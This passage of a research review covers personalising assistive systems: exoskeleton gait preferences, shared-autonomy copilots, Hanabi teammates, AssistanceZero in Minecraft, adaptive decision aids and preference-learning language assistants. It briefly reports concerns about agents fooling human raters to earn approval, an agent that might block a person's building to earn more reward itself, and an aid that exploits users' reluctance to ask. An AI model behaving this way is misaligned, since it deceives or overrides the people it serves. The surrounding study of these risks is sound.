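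In the 2019 study, three people each walked 20 times with step lengths between 8 and 18 cm. They then tried three settings that the program had rated high, medium and low, and ranked them without knowing the program's ratings. All three people's rankings matched the program's, which would happen by chance only once in 216 times.

In *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (2020), Tucker, Cheng and colleagues adjusted six features of an exoskeleton's gait, including step length, step duration and pelvis tilt. Ten values of each would make a million combinations, too many to re-estimate between walks. Their program therefore considers only the settings along a line in a random direction through its current best guess, plus those that already appear in the wearer's feedback.

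Six able-bodied volunteers made 30 walks each, which gave at most 29 comparisons per person. The researchers then had each volunteer compare the learned gait with four random ones, without telling them that the test had begun. Four people preferred the learned gait every time, one preferred it three times, and one only once. Random choices would produce a total of at least 20 out of 24 only about once in 1,300 times, but the individual results are weaker evidence, since someone choosing at random would pick the learned gait all four times once in 16.

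Beating random gaits also doesn't show that the learned gait was personal, because a gait that suited everybody would have won too. Having each volunteer try the gait learned for somebody else would have been more informative. The study does have other evidence that people differ. A measure that favours dynamic gaits, which rely on momentum to stay upright, predicted every recorded preference of two volunteers but only one in eight of a third volunteer's. An opposing measure that favours gaits closer to static balance predicted all of the third volunteer's preferences.

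### The wearer with a dial

A simpler system would let the wearer adjust the settings herself. *The role of user preference in the customized control of robotic exoskeletons* (Ingraham, Remy and Rouse, 2022) studied this with ankle exoskeletons. The study had 24 participants, according to Exoskeleton Report's *Letting Exoskeleton Users Choose Their Own Settings Dynamic Walking 2020* (2022). Schäfer and colleagues write that participants in this kind of study adjusted the strength and timing of the push without seeing the numbers, and reliably identified the setting they preferred. Participants' height and weight, which engineers commonly use for tuning, had no effect on the settings they chose, according to the University of Michigan's *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings* (2022). A fixed rule based on body measurements would therefore have missed their preferences.

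Schäfer and colleagues gave 11 people a thumbstick that controlled four timings of a hip exoskeleton. Participants took 10.9 minutes on average to find a setting they liked, and typically tried about 30 settings. Letting people tune the device themselves is therefore a strong alternative to a learning algorithm, though none of these studies compared the two on the same device. Participants changed only one timing at a time in 97.5% of their adjustments, which is a poor way to search when the best value of one timing depends on another. Schäfer and colleagues suggest giving people some guidance. An algorithm is more likely to be worth using when there are more timings or other parameters to adjust.

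*User preference optimization for control of ankle exoskeletons* (2023) describes a method for tuning four parameters that starts from other people's data. According to the University of Michigan's *Choosing exoskeleton settings like a Pandora radio station*, one program generates variations on settings that earlier users liked, and a neural network trained on those users' data ranks them. The wearer then compares a highly ranked setting with her previous choice, and her answer shapes the next batch. Like other forms of pooled learning, this method gives someone unlike the earlier users a poor starting guess. The method in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026) uses only data from the live interaction.

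Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025), in *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, cut the number of comparisons to 12. In each comparison, eight people walked for 20 seconds with one setting, five seconds without help and 20 seconds with another, so each person walked for about nine minutes. The program learned a weight for each of six features of the push, and scored a setting by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. This keeps the problem small, but a stronger push always scores better or always scores worse, so the score cannot represent someone who likes a medium push and dislikes both weaker and stronger ones.

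The eight people ended up with different settings, and their choices stayed consistent when the researchers offered them altered versions. But the alterations were large. They changed the peak push by 2 newton-metres, when it could vary by only 3 in the main experiment. A program could pass this check with only a rough estimate of the person's preferences.

*Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (2026) reports a much longer procedure. Six people tested an ankle exoskeleton and six tested an elbow exoskeleton, with three people doing both. The ankle study collected 100 comparisons at each walking speed. Participants also rated every setting as unacceptable, ambiguous or acceptable. If someone preferred a setting they had rated lower, they repeated the rating and the comparison until the two agreed. This gives the program cleaner data but removes some of the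 evidence of how often people contradict themselves, so the final answers are consistent partly because of the procedure.

### Do comfortable settings save energy?

Early studies couldn't establish whether people prefer settings that reduce their effort. In the 2019 trial, Tucker and colleagues recorded energy use but found that it didn't indicate preference, because wearers of the Atalante exoskeleton don't have to make an effort to walk. Ramella and colleagues measured how well the motors worked with the wearer's movements. People preferred settings in which the motors pushed in time with their legs, but this measurement reflects the machine's power rather than the wearer's effort.

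Schäfer and colleagues found that participants used 16.6% less energy with their chosen settings than when they wore the exoskeleton with the motors giving no help. Part of that saving only makes up for carrying the device, and the researchers estimate a 13.1% saving compared with not wearing it.

It is less clear whether the personal settings produced the energy saving. Preferred timings differed between people by up to 22.5% of a stride, but when the researchers moved a timing by 4% or 8% of a stride from someone's chosen value, the saving didn't change significantly. A standard setting, which the study did not include, might therefore have saved many of them just as much energy. The result does show that these people could choose timings for comfort without losing the energy saving. *Understanding patient preference in prosthetic ankle stiffness* raises but does not answer the question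 of whether users prefer settings that are good for them in the long term.

Participants also felt less in control of their own movements when the motors helped them, even though they had chosen the setting themselves. Their average score for this sense of agency was 0.80 out of 1 without help and 0.49 with it.

All the participants in these comparison studies and in Schäfer's study were able-bodied. Tucker and colleagues expect people with paraplegia to have different preferences. Many also have less feeling in their legs, so they may get less of the immediate feedback that makes the method attractive.

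### An agent that shares the controls

A pilot has to act continuously and can't stop to compare, as an exoskeleton wearer can, so an agent that helps her has to decide many times a second whether to follow her commands. In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) had people land a spacecraft in a video game. The agent, or copilot, was given the craft's position and speed but not the landing site, so it had to infer where to go from the pilot's commands.

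The copilot learns a value *Q* for each action, which is the total future reward it expects after taking that action now. Part of the reward is a fixed penalty for speed and tilt. The rest comes at the end, when the pilot lands at the right place or crashes. An agent acting alone would take the action with the highest *Q*. This one first subtracts the value of the worst action from every *Q*, giving *Q′*, and keeps the set of actions that are good enough:

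$$F=\{a : Q'(a)\geq(1-\alpha)\,Q'(a^*)\}$$

Here *a\** is the best action and α is the tolerance, between 0 and 1. The copilot takes the action in *F* that is most similar to the pilot's command. At α = 0 it always takes the best action, and at α = 1 it always obeys the pilot.

The spacecraft has six possible actions, since it can steer left, right or not at all, with its main engine on or off. Similarity is the number of these two controls that match the command. Suppose that the craft is falling fast and the pilot steers left with the engine off:

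| Action | *Q′* | Controls matching the command |
|---|---|---|
| Engine on, no steering | 10 | 0 |
| Engine on, left | 8 | 1 |
| Engine on, right | 6 | 0 |
| Engine off, left (the command) | 3 | 2 |
| Engine off, no steering | 2 | 1 |
| Engine off, right | 0 | 1 |

With α = 0.6, an action needs a value of at least 4. The pilot's command falls below that, so the copilot steers left as the pilot wants but turns the engine on. With α = 0.8, the cut-off drops to 2 and the copilot carries out the command unchanged.

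The tolerance doesn't guarantee any fixed level of safety, because the cut-off also depends on how bad the worst action is. If steering right with the engine off became 10 points worse and no other action changed, the other five values in the table would each rise by 10. At α = 0.6, the cut-off would be 8 and the command would score 13, so the copilot would let it through even though it is no safer than before.

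Twelve people played 30 rounds alone and 30 with the copilot, with half starting alone and half starting with the copilot. The copilot was first trained without a pilot, then trained further on each person's data, with α set at 0.6. Every participant landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often with the copilot than alone. Participants and the copilot together also landed more often than the copilot did by itself, but the human input led to more crashes. Some participants found the copilot inconsistent and thought it focused too much on steadying the craft and too little on landing it.

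These results show that having a copilot helps, but they don't show whether training it on the individual pilot helps, because nobody flew with a copilot that had skipped that training. Reddy and colleagues did test this with simulated pilots. One reacted slowly, one sometimes pressed the wrong key, and one only signalled the direction of the landing site and ignored gravity. The slow pilot landed 31% of the time with a copilot trained on its own flying, 38% with one trained on the pilot that pressed wrong keys, and 29% with one trained without any pilot. The signalling pilot landed 46% of the time with its own copilot and at most 10% with the others. Personal training mattered when a pilot used the controls in an unusual way, and otherwise made little difference.

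The same paper reports a test with a real drone, in which four people had to land on a pad with the camera pointing at a given object. They rarely reached the pad alone but did so consistently with the copilot. Reddy and colleagues call this evidence mainly anecdotal. The test also didn't try the tolerance rule at intermediate values, because α was 1 whenever the pilot pressed a key and 0 when she didn't, so the pilot and the copilot in effect took turns.

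A later system, described in *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings* (2022), replaced the flight room's motion-tracking equipment with two depth cameras and inferred which of nine platforms the pilot wanted to land on. With its help, the success rate of 28 participants rose from 51.4% to 98.2%, and they reported a lower workload. The paper leaves open how the assistant could tell pilots what it is trying to do. Without such feedback, a pilot whose drone drifts towards the wrong platform has to work out whether she or the assistant is responsible.

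### Driving as people think they drive

An agent in a self-driving car could also learn from its owner, for instance by watching her drive and copying her style. This assumes she wants to be driven the way she drives. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested that assumption in a simulator with 15 students.

Participants first drove a 9.6-mile route. In a later session they rode as passengers while the simulated car drove in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the steering so that people wouldn't recognise their own drive. After each task, participants rated how much they would like each style for everyday use and how similar it was to their own.

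Nine of the 15 people preferred a different style from their own on at least one of the four tasks, and overall the preferred styles were more defensive than their own. The difference was significant on only two tasks, and on one the preferred styles were slightly less defensive. The analysis also treats each person's four tasks as if they came from different people, which makes the overall result look more certain than it is.

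Depending on the task, 46% to 67% of participants failed to identify their own driving style, yet 80% to 93% preferred the style they believed was theirs. Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive. However, participants gave both ratings in the same interview, so they might have believed a style was theirs because they had just enjoyed it. A later simulator study, *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), also found that people misidentified their own style and rated it below a more passive one.

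A car that copied its owner's driving would thus often give her a ride she likes less, and her own description of how she drives would be unreliable. Having her ride in several styles and compare them avoids both problems, as it does with exoskeletons. However, the 2024 study notes that preferences could change as self-driving cars become more common.

### When both sides are learning

People also adapt to the machine as they use it. Suppose a pilot needs 10 units of thrust but pushes the stick only far enough for 5. If only one side corrects, either because the machine doubles its response to the stick or because she pushes twice as far, she gets 10 on the next attempt. If both correct, she gets 20. If the machine then halves its response and she pushes half as far, she gets 5 again, and this can repeat indefinitely. If each side makes only part of the correction, multiplying by about 1.4,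 she gets about 10 on the next attempt.

Real operators do adapt in this way. *Behavioural energetics in human locomotion* describes runners who wore a spring between their legs. The spring reduced the energy needed to swing the legs, as the designers intended, but the runners also began taking shorter, quicker steps, which saved further energy. In Reddy's drone test, pilots flying alone gave commands at a steady rate. With the copilot, they turned the camera towards the object and then mostly let go of the controls. A copilot that had learned from pilots flying alone would soon have been receiving a different pattern of commands.

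Most learning algorithms don't account for the operator adapting to the machine. Reddy's copilot treats the pilot as part of the environment, like wind, and this kind of learning works best when the environment's behavior doesn't change. Reddy and colleagues call the pilot's adaptation an open problem, and say that accounting for it might improve training and help establish whether the learning converges.

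Designers reduce the problem by keeping the machine's behavior fixed for a while. Exoskeleton researchers hold each setting constant while the wearer judges it. Reddy's copilot learned only between rounds, mainly to stop the game from lagging, but this also meant that it didn't change during a landing. The tolerance rule helps too, because a pilot whose commands usually have their normal effect can still learn from her own mistakes.

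Designers can also let people practise first. Ramella's participants walked for ten minutes before their comparisons. That may be far too little, since Schäfer and colleagues cite an experiment in which wearers kept saving significantly more energy until they had practised for about 109 minutes, spread over several days. *Validation of a modified visual analogue scale to measure user-perceived comfort* asked newcomers to rate about ten ankle settings twice within roughly an hour of walking, and its analysis assumes that their sense of comfort stayed the same throughout. But the settings people choose in their first hour may change as they gain experience.

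The algorithm in the 2020 Atalante study would be slow to detect a change in the wearer's preferences, because it keeps every comparison and gives old ones the same weight as new ones. Tucker and colleagues leave changing preferences to future work. The algorithm could also help create the preference it finds. As its estimate becomes more certain, it proposes more settings close to the current best one, so the wearer practises most with those and may come to prefer them because they are familiar. Testing the final gait against random ones wouldn't reveal this, since the random ones would be less familiar.

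This could happen without an influence incentive, because the program picks each setting by how much she is predicted to like it now and doesn't plan to change her taste. Reddy's copilot does plan ahead, and its value estimates include the pilot's reactions, so it could in principle learn to provoke commands that are easier to work with. But it optimises only within each landing, which lasts at most 20 seconds, so it has no incentive to change how the pilot will fly tomorrow.

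## Learned teammates and adaptive decision aids

Exoskeleton wearers chose the settings they liked, so the goal was to match their preferences. When a person and an agent work together on a scored task, the person may want a different partner even if the team scores well. Researchers have studied this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game.

In the two-player version, each player sees her partner's five cards but not her own. Together they build five piles, one for each colour, from 1 up to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. On her turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint that points out every card of one colour or one number in her partner's hand. Hints are limited, and three wrong plays end the game. The players can't communicate in any other way, so they have to work out why their partner gave one hint and not another.

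An agent can learn the game by playing with copies of itself, but the copies tend to develop a private code. An agent called SAD averaged 24.0 points with its own copy but 3.0 with partners it had not trained with. A later training method, Other-Play, makes such codes harder to form, and an agent trained this way averaged 22.5 points with unfamiliar programs.

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared an Other-Play agent with SmartBot, which follows handwritten rules. Twenty-nine adults played three games with each, without knowing which was which. Scores with the two bots did not differ significantly, although a study of this size could have missed a modest difference.

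The players clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better, felt that it understood them better and thought it was the better player. Three people each reached 24 points in at least one game with the learned agent. Over three games with each bot, they scored 57, 68 and 70 points with the learned agent and 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot, yet all three gave SmartBot the strongest preference the questionnaire allowed. Mental effort was the only measure on which the two bots were about equal. Comments suggest that the learned agent was sometimes easy to play with because people had stopped trying to cooperate with it.

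The 19 players who considered themselves experienced rated the learned agent much lower than the other ten did, while both groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is difficult with an unpredictable partner. Some Other-Play agents, for example, give a colour hint to tell their partner to discard the fifth card. A person who takes the hint as information about colour would need a lot of practice to work out what it means.

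Both bots had fixed policies, so neither adapted to the individual player. The players improved between the first and second set of games by adjusting their own play.

### Which partners people rate highly

Four years later, the same group tested eight bots on 241 people, each of whom played four games with one bot and four with another (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*). Agents trained by off-belief learning got some of the highest ratings for teamwork. The simplest of these agents acts only on the facts of the game, without any private conventions, and each later agent assumes that its partner plays like the one before it. People can therefore like a learned partner, and their dislike in the first study may have come from how that agent was trained.

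Players in the second study rated SmartBot and the Other-Play agent similarly. Their experience may explain the change, since the study recruited mostly from a general pool of volunteers, and the less experienced players in 2021 had also rated the two about equally.

A team's score only weakly predicted how much the person liked the bot. Excluding a bot that moved at random, the correlation between score and teamwork rating was 0.20, so score accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings. Obvious blunders seemed to matter more. Players could press a button when a move looked questionable. When they pressed it after a bot played a card, the card was already known to be unplayable 43% of the time.

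Siu and colleagues also estimate that discarding a known playable card one percentage point more often lowers a bot's rating by 9 points on a 35-point scale. This estimate is unreliable because no bot except the random one made the mistake more than about 0.5% of the time in the games used to measure its frequency. It also comes from only seven bots, which differed in many other ways.

None of these bots adapted to its player either. Nobody will play the millions of games that training requires, so one alternative is to model a person's play and have the agent practise with the model. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) takes this approach in Hanabi. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), 94 people played with a human, a rule-based agent and a learned agent, but the learned agent had trained with the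 rule-based one. Participants played only two rounds with each partner, which would give an adaptive agent little to learn from. Xiao, Wang and colleagues write in *Implementation of Human-AI Interaction in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that recent studies confirm that adaptive collaborators improve success and satisfaction, but they cite only one study.

### A goal that only the person knows

An agent that adapts during a task needs a reason to find out what its partner wants. Assistance games provide one by giving the person and the agent the same reward but telling only the person what it depends on. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, write their shared objective as

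$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}R(s_t,a_t^{H},a_t^{R};\theta)\right]$$

Here *a*ᴴ is the person's action, *a*ᴿ is the agent's action, γ is the discount factor and θ is the person's goal. The agent does not observe θ and must infer it from the person's actions, much as the copilot in the spacecraft game had to infer the landing site.

Suppose a person and an agent are building a house, and each correct block earns 1 point while each wrong block loses 1. The agent has time to place 20 blocks. It is sure about ten blocks in the foundation and 60% sure that the person wants an extra row on the walls, which would take the other ten.

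If the agent builds the row first and is right, it earns 20 points. If it is wrong, it loses 10 points and has time to win back only 10, which leaves it with 0. Its average is therefore 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 0 = 12. If it starts with the foundation and she shows the height of the walls in the meantime, it earns 10 points for certain and adds the row only if she wants it, for an average of 10 + 0.6 × 10 = 16. Watching her before deciding on the row thus earns 4 more points on average, but an agent that treated its 60% guess as certain would expect 20 points either way and have no reason to wait.

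This reward depends on the person's actual goal rather than her approval, so an agent could not raise it by pretending to help. This is the main advantage Laidlaw and colleagues claim over reinforcement learning from human feedback, where an agent can earn a good rating by fooling the person who gives it.

Earlier researchers had solved only small assistance games, with around ten possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in Minecraft, a block-building video game, using houses that people had designed for an earlier study. It has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, so the agent can't check them one by one.

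A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm learned to place almost no blocks, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. Even after the researchers improved the method, the agent built only 7% of the house. One of their changes was to reward the agent only for its own blocks. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the agent might earn more reward by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

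The paper's own algorithm, AssistanceZero, learns to predict the goal separately from learning what to do. A neural network predicts which type of block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search program uses these predictions to simulate many sequences of moves by the agent and the person, and the agent learns to favour the moves that lead to the most reward. The agent built 27% of the house and reduced the simulated person's actions from 200 to 158.

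During training, the program is given the intended house, so it can calculate the reward. With a real person it can't, because the intended house isn't available, and the agent's weights stay fixed. The agent still adapts because its network takes the session's history as input, so its prediction of the house can change with every block she places or breaks. This is closer to Kate's assistant reading its notes than to the nightly updates in HeartSteps, but it happens within the task and nobody has to write notes.

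### Building with real people

In the human trial, each of 16 participants built the same house five times, once for practice and then, in varying order, once alone and once with each of three assistants. The assistants were AssistanceZero, an experienced human player, and an agent trained to imitate a human assistant. Only the participants could see a blueprint of the house.

On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 on average, the imitating agent's at 1.7 and the human assistant's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Laidlaw and colleagues call their agent nearly as helpful as the human in one place, but elsewhere they describe a sizeable gap, which fits the ratings better.

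Participants particularly liked how the agent responded to corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, the agent would break the rest. A correction therefore took little effort and had an immediate, visible effect, which was not true of the Hanabi bots or PEARL's thumbs-down button.

The trial didn't include an agent trained with human feedback on its actions, because it is hard to judge whether a single step to the left is helpful. The claimed advantage over that method is therefore still theoretical. The imitating agent was also a fairly weak comparison, since it learned to assist from about nine recorded sessions.

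The trial also avoided the problem of changing preferences. In this game, θ is fixed from the start, and the blueprint gave participants no reason to change their minds. If someone decided halfway through that she wanted lower walls, the agent could mistake her earlier, higher walls for evidence about her new goal. The model also leaves out how the agent's building might change what she wants, for example if she saw an unexpected balcony and liked it.

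### Does the agent need to understand people?

The main objection to assistance games is that the agent needs a correct model of how people act. Someone building a wall might leave a gap because she wants a window, can't reach the spot or has made a mistake. An agent that always treats gaps as deliberate will misread the last two cases, and observing her for longer may only make it more confident in its error.

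Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human builders. Two assumed that people pursue their goal almost optimally, and one of these allowed for random errors, roughly as the Boltzmann model does. Both predicted real people's actions badly. They also finished about 96% of a house within five minutes, while real people finished 42%.

Other models learned to imitate five people from 18 recorded sessions. They predicted individual actions much better, but their small errors added up. After ten minutes, even the best had built only 41% of the house, compared with 80% for people. The most useful models combined imitation with planning. The one the researchers chose built 75% of the house in ten minutes and still predicted people's actions well.

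They then trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all the other models. The assistants trained with near-optimal builders did worst, which gives practical support to the criticism of the Boltzmann model. Those trained with the combined models generally did best, and the 16 participants used one of these.

The reply to the objection is that an imperfect model can still be useful if it draws on real behaviour. That is convincing for Minecraft, where each block is evidence about a clearly defined house and a mistake is easy to undo. The same case would be harder to make for career advice, where nobody has a collection of finished goals to train on. Laidlaw and colleagues propose extending the method to chatbots, with one language model playing the user and another judging whether the task is complete. This would reward the chatbot for asking useful questions, but its understanding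 of people would depend on how realistic the simulated user was.

### Learning how much help to give

AssistanceZero helps by doing some of the work. When a person has to make a decision herself, an aid that only gives her an answer may lead her to accept wrong advice or learn less about the subject. An aid could instead learn when to give a full recommendation, when to give only part of the reasoning and when to offer no help.

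*AI Recommendations*, an AlphaGalileo press notice from August 2026, describes such a system, developed by Zana Buçinca, Krzysztof Gajos and Maja Malaya. It reports two online experiments, with 316 and 964 participants. A 2024 preprint by Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reports the same sample sizes and the same kind of task. It is probably an earlier version of the journal article the notice is based on, although the co-authors differ.

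Participants read about fictional people and chose the better of two sets of exercises for each. One was Daniel, a 31-year-old cook with obesity who wanted to lose weight and become more flexible. The researchers designed the task to resemble choosing a medical treatment, where a clinician must weigh a patient's aims, health and preferences. An exercise expert determined the correct answers, and a simulated AI gave wrong advice on a little over a quarter of the questions in the two experiments.

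For each question, the agent could offer no help, a recommendation with an explanation, the explanation alone, or a button that revealed the recommendation and explanation. In Daniel's case, the explanation was that pilates supports flexibility, so the participant still had to work out which set to choose. The agent based its choice on the question's topic, whether the AI was right, the person's earlier answers, and their need for cognition, a trait that describes how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. The researchers measured this trait with four questions and divided people into a high and a low group.

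The reward combined two aims:

$$r=(1-\lambda)p+\lambda d$$

Here *p* is 1 if the person answers the current question correctly, and *d* is 1 if she later answers a test question on the same topic correctly without help. With λ = 0, the agent learned to maximise immediate accuracy and ignored later rewards, while with λ = 1 it learned to maximise the person's learning and counted future rewards at almost full value. The data came from 142 earlier participants who had received randomly varied kinds of help. The policies then stayed fixed, so the system responded to changes in a person's record but did not learn more about how she reacted to help.

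### Right answers and learning

In both experiments, people in each personality group answered more questions correctly with the policy trained for accuracy than people who always saw a recommendation and explanation. In the second experiment, they also did better than people who got random help or only explanations. One of the two groups in each experiment outperformed the AI alone. In the first experiment, the high group got 75% right with the policy's help, compared with 59% for people alone and 71% for the AI alone.

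These gains depend on information that a real system wouldn't have. According to the press notice, the agent takes the AI's confidence into account, but in the preprint's experiments the agent had access to whether the AI's answer was correct, and it usually withheld wrong answers. With only two options, a system with this information could always recommend the correct one. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that the simplification is unrealistic. A real aid would have to estimate its own reliability, so it would sometimes hide good advice and show bad advice.

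Even with this information, there was room for improvement, since someone in the first experiment's high group who accepted every correct recommendation and answered the other questions as well as people did alone would have scored about 88%. The experiments also didn't test a simple rule that always showed correct advice and hid wrong advice, so it's unclear how much the learned policy added beyond that rule.

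The evidence for learning was weaker. In the first experiment, people with a low need for cognition did better on the final test after using the learning policy than after using the accuracy policy. This suggests a conflict between answering correctly now and managing without help later. But they learned no more than people who had always received recommendations, and people with a high need for cognition showed no difference between the policies. The larger second experiment found no significant difference in learning between the policies in either group.

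In a separate comparison in the second experiment, people with a low need for cognition learned more from explanations alone than from explanations with recommendations, but they also followed the AI's wrong advice more often. This may be because a misleading explanation can persuade someone who thinks about it carefully. Both results only just reached statistical significance, so they need to be replicated.

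Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the second experiment gave people too little practice, since it reduced the number of questions with help from 21 to 15. The sessions were also short, with a median of about 14 minutes. An agent used at work for a year could improve or erode someone's skills much more, but these experiments were too short to measure that.

### Was the help personal?

To check whether personality affected the policies, the researchers randomly reassigned participants to the high and low groups 1,000 times and trained new policies each time. The original difference between the two groups' learning policies was larger than nearly all the differences produced by chance, but the difference between their accuracy policies was not clearly larger. The evidence for personalisation is therefore strongest for learning, the aim on which the agent had least success.

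Under the accuracy policies, the agent often gave people with a low need for cognition the button when the AI was wrong, instead of withholding help altogether. They pressed it only 21% of the time, compared with 52% in the high group, so they often got no help anyway. The agent was exploiting their reluctance to ask, which in this case kept bad advice from them. If it had misjudged which advice was bad, the same reluctance would have kept good advice from them, and they would have had little chance to notice.

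People's impressions did not reliably reflect these effects. In the second experiment, the high group felt they had learned more with the accuracy policy than with the learning policy, but their test scores did not differ significantly between the two. In the first experiment, people who trusted the AI more also tended to follow its wrong advice more often, although this relationship was only marginal in the high group. Training an aid to earn higher trust ratings could therefore make it worse. The opposite problem occurred in Hanabi, where people disliked Other-Play even though they scored well with it.

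### Interfaces trained by their users

An agent can also adapt the software around a task, such as its layout and menus. *Integrating Human Feedback into a Reinforcement Learning-Based Framework for Adaptive User Interfaces* (Gaspar-Figueiredo, Abrahão and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 33 master's students in computer science, using a trip-planning app and an online-learning site. Each student had a separate agent that could change the colours, text size, arrangement of items, amount of detail and type of menu.

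The agent's reward combined a general model of user experience with a model of each student's preferences. Students trained the second model by giving feedback on examples prepared in advance, so the agent learned from each individual, but not during normal use. Cursor Tab, by contrast, is updated rapidly based on reactions from all its users.

Gaspar-Figueiredo and colleagues report that the adaptive interfaces gave a significantly better user experience than fixed ones, measured by satisfaction and engagement. In their earlier study, where the agent learned from an experimenter's preferences, the improvement was not statistically significant. These results fit the idea that individual feedback helps, but comparing two separate studies is weak evidence for it.

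A better test would give some students an interface trained by somebody else, without telling them, since people may like an interface more just because they helped shape it. Another group could get an ordinary settings menu, because someone who wants larger text usually knows it and can choose it directly, as exoskeleton wearers did with a dial. This would test whether the agent can find good combinations of settings that people would not have found themselves.

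## Language-model assistants that learn one user's preferences

A settings menu may be enough for text size, but it is harder to write one for how an assistant answers questions. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a language model read the ChatGPT conversations of 5,000 people and infer what kind of answers each preferred. About 50% seemed to want long, informative answers and 36% concise ones, so either default would suit many people badly. Some people also wanted different kinds of answers for different subjects, such as step-by-step reasoning in maths but quick takeaways in everyday advice.

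An assistant can store what it learns about a user as written notes, as changes to the model's weights, or as an estimate of which ready-made style the user likes best. Researchers published a method of each kind in 2026.

### Notes and clarifying questions

Kate's assistant, which learned to bring her tea when she was sleepy, illustrates a method called PAHF that Liang and colleagues at Meta published in February 2026. When a request arrives, the program searches its notes about the user for those closest in meaning to the request and gives the language model a summary. If the notes make clear what she wants, the model acts on them. If they don't, it can ask her, and it stores her answer before acting.

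Afterwards, the program checks her reaction for personal information. It saves a correction as a short new note but leaves the notes unchanged after a "thank you". If an old note is similar enough to the new one, the model merges them, and the merged note replaces the old one.

Liang and colleagues prove a result about how much clarifying questions help. Suppose that each question has *m* possible answers and that any answer cuts the agent's chance of a mistake by a factor of *m*. After *k* questions, the chance is at most *m*⁻ᵏ. If a person's preferences change *K* times over *T* requests and a fraction γ of the requests are ambiguous, an agent that asks *k* questions about each ambiguous request and also learns from corrections makes roughly this many mistakes:

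$$K+\gamma T\,m^{-k}$$

If a user makes 1,000 requests, 200 of them ambiguous, and changes preferences three times, an assistant that asks one four-way question per ambiguous request makes about 53 mistakes. Asking two questions per ambiguous request reduces that to about 16.

However, the user has to answer 200 questions in one case and 400 in the other, and the formula counts only mistakes. A practical rule would count both. If a question bothers her a fifth as much as a wrong answer, asking is worthwhile only when the agent's confidence is below 80%, unless it can reuse her reply later. It is often better not to ask how long an answer should be, since she can read a short one and request more almost as quickly as she can answer the question. Asking is well worthwhile before a purchase that she can't return.

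The agent in the experiments followed a simpler rule. It was instructed to ask when a request was ambiguous or depended on taste and the notes didn't settle the matter, but it could ask only one question per task.

The researchers tested the method on 40 simulated users with requests for a household robot and 20 with requests for an online shopping agent. In each case, the agent practised with feedback and then took a test on new requests without any. The researchers then changed the users' preferences and repeated both stages. For the robot tasks, they reversed the preferences, so that someone who had wanted herbal tea when drowsy now wanted an energy drink. For shopping, they reshuffled them at random. The table gives the percentage of test requests that each version of the agent handled correctly:

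| Version of the agent | Robot, before change | Robot, after change | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Notes from questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Notes from corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Notes from both | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

After the preferences changed in the robot tasks, the agent that learned only from questions did worse than the one without notes. It had confidently noted the old preferences, so it had stopped asking. The shopping results don't show the same harm, perhaps because a random reshuffle leaves some old preferences in place.

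Asking questions added little to the final score of an agent that also learned from corrections. In the robot tasks after the change, the difference was half a percentage point, well within the margin of error. Asking helped mainly earlier, when the agent knew nothing about the user and would otherwise have made a bad first guess.

Even the best version, which ran on GPT-4o, got about three in ten robot requests wrong after practising with perfectly consistent users. With GPT-4.1 it got about two in ten wrong, and newer models would probably do better.

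### A rule with one exception

Suppose a woman likes short answers except when she asks about her health. She starts by asking the assistant how to get red wine out of a shirt. It has no notes about her and writes six paragraphs, and she replies, "Shorter, please." The assistant should generalise and record that she prefers short answers. One question about a stain isn't much evidence, but if the guess is wrong, she can correct it with one more message.

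The next day she asks about the side effects of her new blood-pressure tablets. The assistant finds its note and answers in two sentences. It should have asked how much detail she wanted, or at least offered a longer version, because the note came from a very different question and leaving out a side effect could matter a great deal. PAHF probably wouldn't ask, because the note seems to apply. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a note that ignores context can make the agent confidently wrong, and that only a correction will then help.

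She replies, "I need more detail than that." The model can turn this into at least three different notes:

| Note after her reply | Her next question about a stain | Her next question about a sore knee |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers detailed answers | Too long | Right length |
| Prefers short answers, except about her tablets | Right length | Too short |
| Prefers short answers, except about her health | Right length | Right length |

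The last note is correct for her, but her message gives no reason to prefer it to the one about tablets. Someone else could have sent the same reply and wanted detail only about that medicine. The assistant should record the narrow exception and, when the question about the knee arrives, ask whether she wants detail there too. Her answer would settle how to treat a whole group of later questions. The program might also classify her reply as too different from the old note to merge them, and keep two separate notes. Getting the next answer right would then depend on its search finding both.

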